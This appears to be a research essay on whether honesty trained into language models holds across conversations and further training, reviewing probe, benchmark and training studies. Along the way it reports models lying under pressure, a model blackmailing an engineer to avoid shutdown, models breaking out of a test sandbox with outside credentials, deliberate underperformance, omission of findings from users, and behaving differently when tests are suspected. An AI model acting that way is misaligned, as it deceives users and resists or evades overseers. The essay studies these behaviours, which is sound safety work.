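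Labels can also capture something unintended. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a direction meant to separate questions a model could answer correctly from questions it couldn't. The three models declined to answer so often that abstentions made up 68 to 92 per cent of the "no correct answer" group, so the direction mostly showed whether a model would decline.

### A direction that flips during a conversation

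In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth direction keeps its meaning while the model's weights stay fixed. Their main model was Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning that "yes" is usually right. They then removed ambiguous questions by hand. They gave Gemma each question with "Yes" filled in as the answer, then with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. This showed how Gemma represented each answer, including answers it would not have given itself.

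They fitted the probe on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and summarised its performance with a margin:

margin = Σ [score(correct answer) − score(wrong answer)]

If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong answer −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the correct answer later scores −1 and the wrong one 2, the same question subtracts 3. A negative margin means the model now represents wrong answers as more factual than correct ones, at least along this direction.

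A simple game made the margin negative. The user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted replies then included claims that all the Fortune 500 companies were in Antarctica and that the Earth was larger than the sun. After these few exchanges, wrong answers to new science questions scored higher than correct ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. This may be because the original probe had learned which answer was *appropriate*, which in ordinary conversation is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and fitted a new probe to identify the factual answer with or without the game.

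They then tested the new probe on two longer conversations that other models had produced or written. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed each script to Gemma as though Gemma had written the model's part. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as its accuracy in per cent shows:

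| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

An answer about consciousness counts as correct here if it denies consciousness, though some philosophers would dispute that. The chakras conversation is therefore the better test, and it produced the larger drop. It also affected what Gemma said about itself, so the change spread somewhat beyond chakras.

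Stories changed Gemma's representations much less than the conversations did. After Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its representations of the relevant facts hardly changed. A story about a language model, also called Gemma, becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect.

The flip was strong in the 27-billion-parameter model and somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version. The 4-billion version hardly changed, though that may be because it was worse at following a long conversation. Three sizes from one family are only weak evidence that more capable models flip more. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, but its knowledge of the other topics was too limited for a fair test.

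### A changed concept or a new role

Gemma's concept of truth may have changed during the conversation, but Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma took on a role in which different claims count as true. They had Gemma process a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few exchanges, the representations flipped back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Switching roles would explain this pattern more naturally than a concept of truth that changed with every message.

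The other results fit the role explanation too. A replayed script had about the same effect as a conversation that Gemma took part in. The representations of general facts stayed in place, but they should have moved if the concept of truth itself had changed. The weak effect of stories suggests that the content matters less than who appears to be asserting it. When Lampinen and colleagues added a message telling the model that it was under evaluation and a reply in which it criticised its earlier claims, the representations of chakras moved considerably back towards the facts but did not recover completely. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly shrank.

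A third possibility is that Gemma's concept of truth stayed the same and its judgments of particular claims changed. A long conversation in which a model describes its experiences might count as some evidence that it has them. But this doesn't explain why the representations reversed each time the speaker changed in the argument.

If the role explanation is right, the trained value may still fail while the role lasts. Suppose a model's aversion to stating falsehoods depends on this direction. When the model is playing a god, its claim to be a god is no longer represented as false along that direction, so the claim doesn't trigger the aversion. Anthropic's exemption for performative assertions would not cover the claim if a user had sincerely asked about chakras and did not realise that the model was playing a part.

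Lampinen and colleagues also tried *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to change what the model does. With no prior conversation, steering with the direction they used made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was roughly the same as with no conversation. Developers who tried to make a model more honest this way could therefore make it less honest in some conversations, and a few successful tests would not rule this out.

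The study covered only a few conversations and did not establish how the flip happens. Most of the measurements came after the answer was already in place, so they can't show that the representation caused Gemma to give it.

### Drift during training

Training changes the weights, so it could permanently change how a model represents a concept. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) measured this for everyday concepts. They took the model's activation vectors for 50 examples of a concept, scaled them to the same length, and averaged them to get the concept's *axis*. They defined the drift between two stages of training as one minus the cosine of the angle between the concept's axes at those stages. Drift is 0 if the axes point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

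They trained Qwen2-VL, a small model that handles images and text, to answer questions about pictures. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the axes in the last of the five layers they tracked had drifted by about 0.026, or 13 degrees, while those in the earlier layers had hardly changed. An aversion that still responded to the old axis would receive 97.4 per cent of a signal along the new one, so a turn of this size would probably do little harm. The axes moved much further during pretraining. In an image network that Tang and colleagues trained from scratch, those in the final block moved by between 0.65 and 0.87 after the tenth pass through the data, or roughly 70 to 83 degrees. An aversion that still responded to the old axis would then receive at most about a third of the signal.

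Some of the 0.026 could be noise. Two axes fitted to separate sets of 50 examples in an unchanged model differed by 0.014 on average, and by 0.007 with 100 examples each. But Tang and colleagues probably used the same pictures before and after training, which would cancel out most of this noise. In another experiment they found an average drift of less than 0.000007, which would be very unlikely with fresh samples.

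That other experiment gave a small language model 750 steps of reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The model's axes barely moved, even though it trained for almost four times as many steps. The number of steps therefore doesn't determine the drift, although the two experiments also differed in model, task and training method. For one concept, "minute", the activations did cluster more tightly around their axis. Training had little effect on ability, raising accuracy on new problems from 51.2 to 53.6 per cent.

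These runs are too short and too narrow to show what happens to honesty in a frontier model. They involved concepts such as zebras and division, and neither run rewarded the model for misrepresenting anything. In the picture task, the last layer's axes were still rotating when training stopped. A much longer run, or one that rewarded misleading sales letters, might move a concept of honesty much further.

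A concept can also be present in a network without affecting its output. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, examined seven small models at eight points in pretraining. They broke the activations into components, suppressed as many as they could, and ran the rest of the network on what remained. Keeping a median of 6.6 per cent of the available capacity was enough to preserve the model's predictions, though accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. Reproducing the activations themselves required keeping 73 per cent. Much of what a probe can detect may therefore have little effect on a model's output, and the direction representing a concept might drift a long way without changing that output.

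Bernas and colleagues did not track individual concepts from one stage of training to the next, so the study doesn't show when any particular concept starts to affect predictions. The models also did not develop in a common pattern. As training went on, suppressing components tended to disturb predictions more in the three Pythia models and less in one of the EuroBERT models.

### Reading one version with another's probe

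A more direct test of stability is to fit a truth probe on one version of a model and use it on a later version. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) did this with Mistral 7B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. In the later version, the old probe classified 95.82 per cent of statements about cities correctly, compared with 95.90 per cent for a probe fitted to that version. On Spanish translations, the old probe scored 88.83 per cent and the new one 84.11. For simple facts, post-training left the truth direction almost unchanged. This is better evidence about trained values than the drift in the representation of zebras, because it concerns truth and a developer's own post-training.

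Models of different families or sizes are harder to compare, because their activations can be lists of different lengths and the same position can mean different things. The Llama 2 probes succeeded at both 13 and 70 billion parameters, but researchers fitted a separate probe to each size. This shows that truth can be read from both models, but doesn't show that one direction works for both. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe for deception does carry over between model families, but when the study controlled for answer length, the result held for only two of three families. Changing the language mattered less, as a probe trained only on English lies perfectly separated lies from truths in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, although a perfect score may also mean that the lies were easy to spot.

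### Relations that persist when positions move

If training applied the same 13-degree rotation to every concept in a model, the angles between concepts would not change. "Lie" would be as close to "deceive" as before, and later layers that had rotated with the concepts would work as they did before. A probe fitted before the rotation would be slightly misaligned, but only because it had not been rotated too.

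*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found that relations among concepts are more regular than the concepts' positions. The researchers put about 1,000 words in short prompts that asked a model to think of something about each word, such as the feelings it evokes, and measured how far each word's representation moved from where it was in a neutral prompt. Words moved in many different directions, and no single direction accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation. Abstract words moved less uniformly than concrete ones, so the concept of honesty may shift more than the concept of a table.

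The movements nevertheless followed a similar pattern across models. To predict how a word would move in one model, Hu and colleagues averaged the movements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that had moved like it in a second model. These predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights. The relations among words within a given prompt were also similar across most pairs of models. Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts can be both flexible and stable, since context moves them while their relations remain consistent.

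Their evidence for stability compares different models in the same context. They did not follow one model through a long conversation or further training. Gemma's flip also differs from a rotation that moves all claims together. The answers about chakras switched places while the answers about general facts did not move, so the relations between the two groups changed. A value that depended on how claims are arranged, instead of on one fixed direction, would therefore not have been safe from this change either.

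### One category of lying or several

Honesty should cover all kinds of lying, which is easier if a model represents them as one kind of thing. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this indirectly in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They counted an answer as a lie if the model knew it was false. To find out what a model believed, they asked it a question neutrally, then again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, such as models denying abilities they had, agreeing with mistaken users or inventing reasons for their answers. They then trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied.

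The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking an untrained copy. Training on a wider mix of lies did not help. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve pretending to be unable to do something. But detectors trained on factual lies failed on lies told while playing a role. According to Hopkins and colleagues, *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 test of lie detectors, had also found that detectors fail to generalise across types of lie.

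The models may still have a general category of lying. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, recognised the lies almost perfectly (0.98 to 0.99) from a simple prompt and no special training, so it could evidently apply one word to many kinds of case. The smaller detectors may have learned the typical style of each setting because that was easier. Some of the labels may also have been wrong. About a quarter changed when another model reviewed them, and Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a company's spokesman may hold different beliefs in that role. Its answers would then contradict what it had said earlier without being lies, and a detector trained on them would learn to recognise a change of role.

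*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used probes to look for different types of truth and lying inside Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not work on those five types. Probes trained on lies in a setting where the usual expectations were reversed did worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.28. But a probe trained on all the types together did well on each one.

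A joint probe doesn't prove that a single concept underlies the different types of lie. Suppose that ordinary falsehoods differ from truths by one unit along one direction, and sycophantic lies differ from honest answers by one unit along another direction at right angles to it. A probe pointing halfway between the two directions will separate both pairs by 0.71 units, even though the network represents the two distinctions separately. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar pattern for correct and incorrect answers. A probe trained on one dataset could point the wrong way on another, and training on several datasets improved transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models. A joint probe that also detected a kind of lie absent from its training data would be better evidence for a single concept. The detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained on mixed lies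 failed such a test.

The most relevant finding for trained honesty is that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lies away from those of the five types of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes carried over between sycophantic lies and these types much better before post-training than after. Along with the Mistral result, this suggests that the direction for plain facts stays in place while flattering falsehoods come to be represented separately. A value attached to the model's general representation of truth might then cover flattery less well than before. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it would resemble a concept splitting, with the value attached to only one part.

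### Testing whether the referent has moved

A concept's direction and its referent can each change without the other. If a direction turns and everything that depends on it turns too, the same acts still count as honest. A direction can also stay fixed while different acts come to lie on its honest side. Gemma's factuality probe, for example, stayed fixed throughout the conversation about chakras while the answers' positions relative to it changed. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, define a concept by a set of human-labelled examples, so they can measure whether its axis moves but not whether the model would now group different examples together.

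A test for honesty would have to look at the disputed cases. In the running example, researchers could fit a probe to the 980 dialogues on which the literal and accurate-belief readings agree, and see where it puts answers like Mary's. After further training, they would apply the old probe to the new model and also fit a new one to the same 980 dialogues:

| Old probe on the new model | New probe on the new model | Likely explanation |
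|---|---|---|
| Classifies as before | Classifies as before | No relevant change |
| Makes many errors | Classifies as before | The direction moved and the referent stayed; a value tied to the old direction may fail |
| Agrees on clear cases | Classifies Mary's answer differently | The referent may have moved |

The last row needs the word "may" because a probe fitted to these dialogues could match either reading by chance, whichever one fits the model's own concept of honesty. Researchers could fit many probes to the same dialogues and check whether they classify Mary's answer the same way. If half classify it as honest and half don't, the model represents both distinctions, and the probes can't show which of them its trained value follows. To find out, researchers would need to run the suppression test on sales letters once for each representation.

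## Whether trained honesty holds in new situations and after further training

A model that writes a customer a misleading letter may classify the letter as honest, or may classify it as dishonest and send it anyway. To find out which, researchers can collect acts that a panel of people calls dishonest, ask the model whether each act is honest, and separately put it in situations where it could gain by doing the same thing.

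| The model's judgement | It does the act | It avoids the act |
|---|---|---|
| "Dishonest" | Other aims outweigh the value, or the value's pointer is stale | The value holds |
| "Honest" | The concept has moved, or never matched the panel's | Something other than honesty restrains the model |

Suppose the panel chooses 100 acts and the model does 30 of them. If the model calls 27 of those 30 dishonest, its concept of honesty is largely intact. If it calls only three dishonest, giving honesty more weight would do little to prevent these acts, because the model already counts the other 27 as honest.

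Varying how much the model stands to gain by misleading someone can help to distinguish an outweighed value from a stale pointer. If the model's aversion to misleading people is being outweighed, it should hold against a small gain and give way to a large one. If the pointer is stale, the aversion doesn't cover misleading letters, so the model would write one for a trivial gain but refuse to tell a plain lie for the same gain. As with the sales letter, an earlier version's judgement would help to show whether the concept has changed or never matched the intended one.

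### Why a model's stated judgement can mislead

A model can answer "dishonest" just by predicting what people would say, as pessimists expect a capable AI to do. Its answers would then match the panel's even if it planned with other concepts, so when it misbehaved, it would seem to value honesty but give other values more weight. Relying on stated judgements therefore tends to exaggerate how often honesty is outweighed.

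The opposite error is likely when the model has just done the act. The agents in *Trilemma* that argued away their doubts would probably have called their claims honest, although most of these agents had recognised the claims as false a moment earlier. Testers can reduce this error by asking a fresh copy of the model, which has no stake in the answer, about someone else's act.

The values a model reports can also depend on how the question is worded. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and then asked about their values. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, and a test that used only one wording would have missed it.

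Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. A model that suspects a test could show better judgement and conduct, so the tester would record more cases in the table cell where the value holds.

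### A benchmark that separates lying from ignorance

Many tests of honesty reward a model for knowing more, so a model that believes and repeats a common myth scores worse than one that knows the truth but would lie about it for a client. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure lying separately from knowledge. They wrote 1,500 cases, each built around a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020.

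Each case puts the model under pressure to state something false. In some cases the instructions give the model the facts privately and encourage it to tell the user something else. In others it has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or stand by a false claim it made earlier. Ren and colleagues also ask the model about the same proposition neutrally, three times over, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B. The statement under pressure is S, and the truth is T:

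- the model lies if S differs from B;
- the model is inaccurate if B differs from T.

A model that evades the question, or has no stable belief about it, does not count as lying. Another language model extracts the statement (S) and the belief (B) from the replies, and a program compares them. The researchers' hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

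Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among ten leading ones, the share of cases in which the model lied ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for xAI's Grok 2, and no model they show was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The negative correlation may partly come from the scoring. By this definition, only a model with a stable belief can lie, and larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often. Suppose a small model has no stable belief in 40 per cent of cases and lies in half of the rest, or 30 per cent of all cases. A large model that lacks a stable belief in only 10 per cent of cases, and also lies in half of the rest, lies in 45 per cent of all cases. The large model scores 15 points lower even though both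 are equally willing to lie. In a forum post on *The MASK Benchmark*, its creators note that other versions of their honesty measure gave weaker correlations. They are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it falls.

That weaker claim still counts against a simple form of the hopeful view. The larger models knew more and had more settled beliefs, but this did not make them more honest. Ren and colleagues infer that differences in honesty come mainly from how developers design and fine-tune their models.

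### The newest scores

Later results fit that explanation. The best honesty score on Scale AI's public leaderboard, *MASK*, was 96.13 per cent in September 2025. In October 2026, the best score on a later version of the page, Scale Labs' *MASK*, was 96.28 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. Scores differed much more among models released within a few months of one another in 2025, and general ability does not explain gaps of that size. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.33 per cent with its reasoning mode on, compared with 87.87 for Claude Opus 4, 55.93 for an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42.60 for Mistral Medium 3.

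A high score also includes evasive answers and missing beliefs, which Scale Labs puts at roughly 25 to 35 per cent of cases across models. If they made up 30 per cent of cases for a model that scored 96 per cent, the model would have stated its belief openly in only 66 per cent. Evasion is often a reasonable response to an instruction to lie, but skilful evasion can also leave the listener with a false belief.

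MASK scores can fall from one generation to the next, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's published report on its tests of the model), gives Mythos Preview 95.4 per cent on MASK, compared with 90.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview also rejected the premise in 80.0 per cent of questions that rest on a false one, against 76.0 for Opus 4.6. That result is harder to interpret as honesty, because a model has to recognise a false premise before it can decide whether to point it out.

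### Which failure the lies support

MASK covers the conduct half of the test, and one of its side experiments comes close to covering the judgement half. After GPT-4o answered, Ren and colleagues sent it a message meant to remove the pressure to lie and asked it to assess its answer. Its assessments agreed with the benchmark's in 83.6 per cent of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest.

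That figure combines admitted lies with honest statements that the model correctly reported as honest. However, GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent of all cases and was openly honest in at most 46 per cent, so lies made up at least 49 per cent of the cases that count here. Even if every disagreement was a lie that GPT-4o failed to admit, it still admitted about two thirds of its lies. So it applied roughly the same concept as the researchers to most of its lies, and the case belongs in the top left of the table.

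Two other results suggest that the models still had an accurate concept of honesty but gave other goals more weight. Ren and colleagues measured how strongly models preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as hiding a product defect to close a deal. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less. The researchers also found that adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Such an instruction can help only if the model can already distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones.

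In these cases the competing aim was often obedience. Scale Labs estimates that 15 to 25 per cent of the prompts in most categories explicitly ask for a position that contradicts the model's beliefs, as do about half of the disinformation prompts. A model that complies may be giving more weight to its instructions than to honesty, as an employee might when a manager dictates a press statement, without having deception as a goal.

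The agents that Kutasov and colleagues studied showed the same pattern with a different kind of misconduct. In one scenario, a model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. A typical model that chose blackmail first wrote, correctly, that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, and then argued that its goal was too important to give up. It also called the act an ethical grey area, which might be an early sign of a change in what it counted as wrong, or just an excuse.

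### Cases near the boundary

All of this evidence concerns acts that nearly everyone would call dishonest. Ren and colleagues excluded omissions, disputed facts and obvious role play. This makes their results easier to trust but leaves both readings of honesty in the running example untested. A model whose honesty covered only literal truth could get a perfect score on MASK and still give Mary's answer to John.

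Developers' tests can also be narrower than their written standards. Ren and colleagues point out that Anthropic's honesty evaluations in 2023 checked whether a model gave accurate and factual information, which measures knowledge as much as honesty. The honesty chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has one section on factual questions and another on false premises. The company's constitution covers much more, including white lies and overstated confidence, so a model could do well on the chapter's tests and still fall short of the constitution.

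OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) uses a test that could in principle detect more. Researchers took anonymised ChatGPT conversations that had tended to produce deceptive answers, had a new model write the final reply, and gave that model's private reasoning to another model to check for deception. This can expose a true but misleading reply if the reasoning reveals a plan to mislead. But if the model's concept of honesty had changed, the reply would fit its concept of honesty and the reasoning would contain no such plan. A test that depends on reasoning is therefore better at detecting when something else has outweighed honesty than when the model's concept of honesty has changed.

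An experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 produced a borderline case that is hard to classify. Anthropic gave the model a search tool whose results the user could not see, and planted fake results about the company. In some instances the model lied by omission, not telling the user what it had found about Anthropic. If a fresh copy of the model called this dishonest, then most likely some other aim had outweighed honesty, perhaps caution about spreading a damaging story. If it called the omission honest, its concept of dishonesty might not include silence. And if the model suspected that the results were fake, leaving them out may not have been dishonest.

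Overstated claims raise the same problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A research proposal that overstates its novelty misleads the user whether or not the model believes the claim, but the model is dishonest only if it would give a lower estimate when asked neutrally. MASK's method would work here, with a novelty rating in place of a yes-or-no belief.

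Undisclosed shortcuts are a third area where a count of bad acts needs more context. Anthropic put models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Conduct improved greatly as this family of models grew more capable, but the figures don't show how often the models hid the shortcut from the user, so they aren't evidence about honesty. The fall may also be partly because the newest model suspected it was being tested.

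Honesty may also not improve from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests reportedly showed more deception. The increase could reflect a weaker value, stronger competing aims, a stale pointer or a changed concept. To tell which, OpenAI would need to know whether the model recognised those acts as deceptive and whether its predecessor had judged the same acts differently.

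### Training with reasons

Training examples cannot cover every situation a model will meet, so developers need to know what kind of training carries over to new ones. Kutasov and colleagues studied this mainly in Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, measuring how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. These tests measure ethical conduct in general, so they are only indirect evidence about honesty.

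The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and misconduct fell to about 3 per cent. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets of examples, so the difference came from the explanations.

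Another set of examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice, also improved the model's own conduct, even though the model never practised resisting a temptation itself. Training on direct temptations took about 28 times as much text to produce the same improvement. This gives some support to the view that a value can follow a concept, because practice in judging other people's choices changed what the model did. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misconduct stayed at 19 per cent.

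Direct training on temptations can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained that way, almost never chose blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. The blackmail test alone would have made the two models look equally safe.

The value seemed to depend partly on the role the model was playing. In one scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Gemma's representations similarly changed when it took on the role of a god, although here the researchers measured behavior. The honesty a developer trains into an assistant may be weaker when a customer gives the assistant a new name and personality.

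Reasons and background also affect which value a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of their values, and then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples learned different values because the documents they had been trained on first were different. Similarly, in the running example, documents that explain why Mary's answer is dishonest might lead a model to learn the accurate-belief reading. But if developers reuse the labels for a new generation of models and change the documents, the new models could learn a different value without the developers noticing.

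### Honesty after training for capability

Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, which might weaken the values the models learned earlier. Kutasov and colleagues gave further reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, some of which had been trained on documents about the constitution. The benefits of the documents lasted, and the models continued to improve. However, this reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless conduct, which supported the earlier training, so the experiment could not show whether the benefits would last through months of training that rewarded only results.

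OpenAI's experiment addressed that question more directly. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well and another on the same number about AI systems that chose to behave badly. The third received neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

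On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order, though the differences were small. In ordinary conversations, the two copies trained on documents behaved similarly, including on the deception test. On tasks where a model acts as an agent, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. These tasks included programming problems with impossible requirements, where a model could pass the tests only by cheating.

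More surprisingly, on one benchmark of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy trained on stories of bad AI systems behaved better than the one trained on stories of good ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made the subject more prominent for the model, which then learned good conduct more readily in later training. If so, the documents strengthened a concept in the model without determining whether it would favor good or bad conduct.

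The reinforcement learning did not make the model more deceptive in conversation, and scores on every conversational test except blackmail improved as training continued. This is some reassurance that training for capability does not automatically erode honesty. But the rewards came from answers that a program could check, so a correct solution earned the full reward and the model gained nothing by misleading anyone. Training on sales or persuasion would put far more pressure on honesty, and the argument that honesty needs continuing correction is mainly about such training. OpenAI also did not control for whether the models had become better at recognising tests.

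Anthropic and OpenAI used documents with different content, and Anthropic also trained its models with examples and reinforcement learning for good conduct, which OpenAI deliberately left out. The contrast in their results therefore doesn't show that one company has a better method. A plausible interpretation of both studies is that documents help most when later training continues to reward the values they describe.

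The effects of rewarding good conduct directly may carry over more widely. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used realistic scenarios to reinforce beneficial traits and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in fields that the training had not covered. The gains also held when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. But resisting a hostile user doesn't show that a value will survive further training, which changes the model's weights. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents devised training to correct misconduct, but the company did not test whether the gains lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

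A direct test would train a model to be honest, measure its honesty on plain lies and borderline cases, and then make two copies of it. One copy would train further on tasks where misleading people brings no advantage, and the other on tasks where it does. Measuring both again would show how much of any change came from longer training and how much from rewarding deception. The copies' judgements on borderline cases would show whether their concept of honesty had changed along with their behaviour.

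### How training one value affects another

Even training aimed at good conduct can affect honesty in unexpected ways. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied such side effects using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured how each model's adherence to all 66 changed. They tested the models on 11,188 situations in which two values called for different acts.

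If *a* is the share of situations in which a model follows a value before training and *a′* is the share afterwards, the effect is

(*a′* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) when the share rises, and (*a′* − *a*) / *a* when it falls.

Suppose a model acts honestly in 60 per cent of these conflicts, and its developers then train it to be more supportive. If it now acts honestly in 45 per cent, the effect on honesty is −0.15 / 0.60, or −0.25, a loss of a quarter of its honest choices. An increase to 70 per cent would score +0.25, because it would close a quarter of the gap between 60 and 100 per cent. Such a loss is a real risk. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

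Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the effects before training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity as they applied each value gave the best predictions, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible 0.89 or so. The connections between values inside a model therefore differ from what their definitions would suggest. A developer can't tell whether training for kindness will weaken honesty by comparing how a constitution describes the two values, and even comparing internal activity leaves much of the effect unpredicted.

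The pattern of similarities among values was much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is modest evidence that models converge at the level of values. But the models came from only two families, and the earlier cautions about human training text and the boundaries of concepts also apply.

### An average that hides the cases

A model could keep the same honesty score through further training while becoming dishonest about different things. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) found something similar for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence. They followed 30 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, through 741 saved stages of training.

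Each trial began with a short story, such as one in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai supplied the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in some trials and "acceptable" in others, so that every version started from the same place. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The researchers took the rate at which the model changed its verdict after disagreement and subtracted the rate after a neutral remark.

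In OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of training, just after its developers added text containing instructions and before post-training began. Most of the models were already sycophantic by then. Post-training increased sycophancy in some models and reduced it in others, typically by about 0.11. So the common explanation that models learn to flatter when developers reward pleasing answers is at best incomplete.

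Post-training did determine *which* stories a model gave way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern in a finished model from earlier stages of its training, after allowing for verdicts that changed without any pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, predicting from the stage after training on preferences between answers removed 85 per cent of the remaining error. Predicting from a different model, trained from the same starting model by another route, removed only 19 per cent. For one such model, Hermes-3, the chance of a changed verdict on the peanut story rose from 0.12 without disagreement to 0.94 with it.

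These experiments do not measure dishonesty directly. The first verdict was not the model's own, and changing it could sometimes correct a mistake. A model that changes the verdict under pressure may also have changed its judgement, so its new answer may be sincere. To find out, researchers would have to ask a fresh copy about the same story without any pressure. If the copy still called the act wrong, the model had probably said "acceptable" to please the user.

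An unchanged honesty score can hide new failures after a round of training. If a model misleads people in 10 of 100 test cases both before and after training, but only one of those cases is the same, its score stays the same even though it now fails in nine new cases. Testing a related model is a poor substitute for testing the new one. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu-3, results from the model's previous training stage identified the stories on which it would give way most with a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for results from a sibling model.
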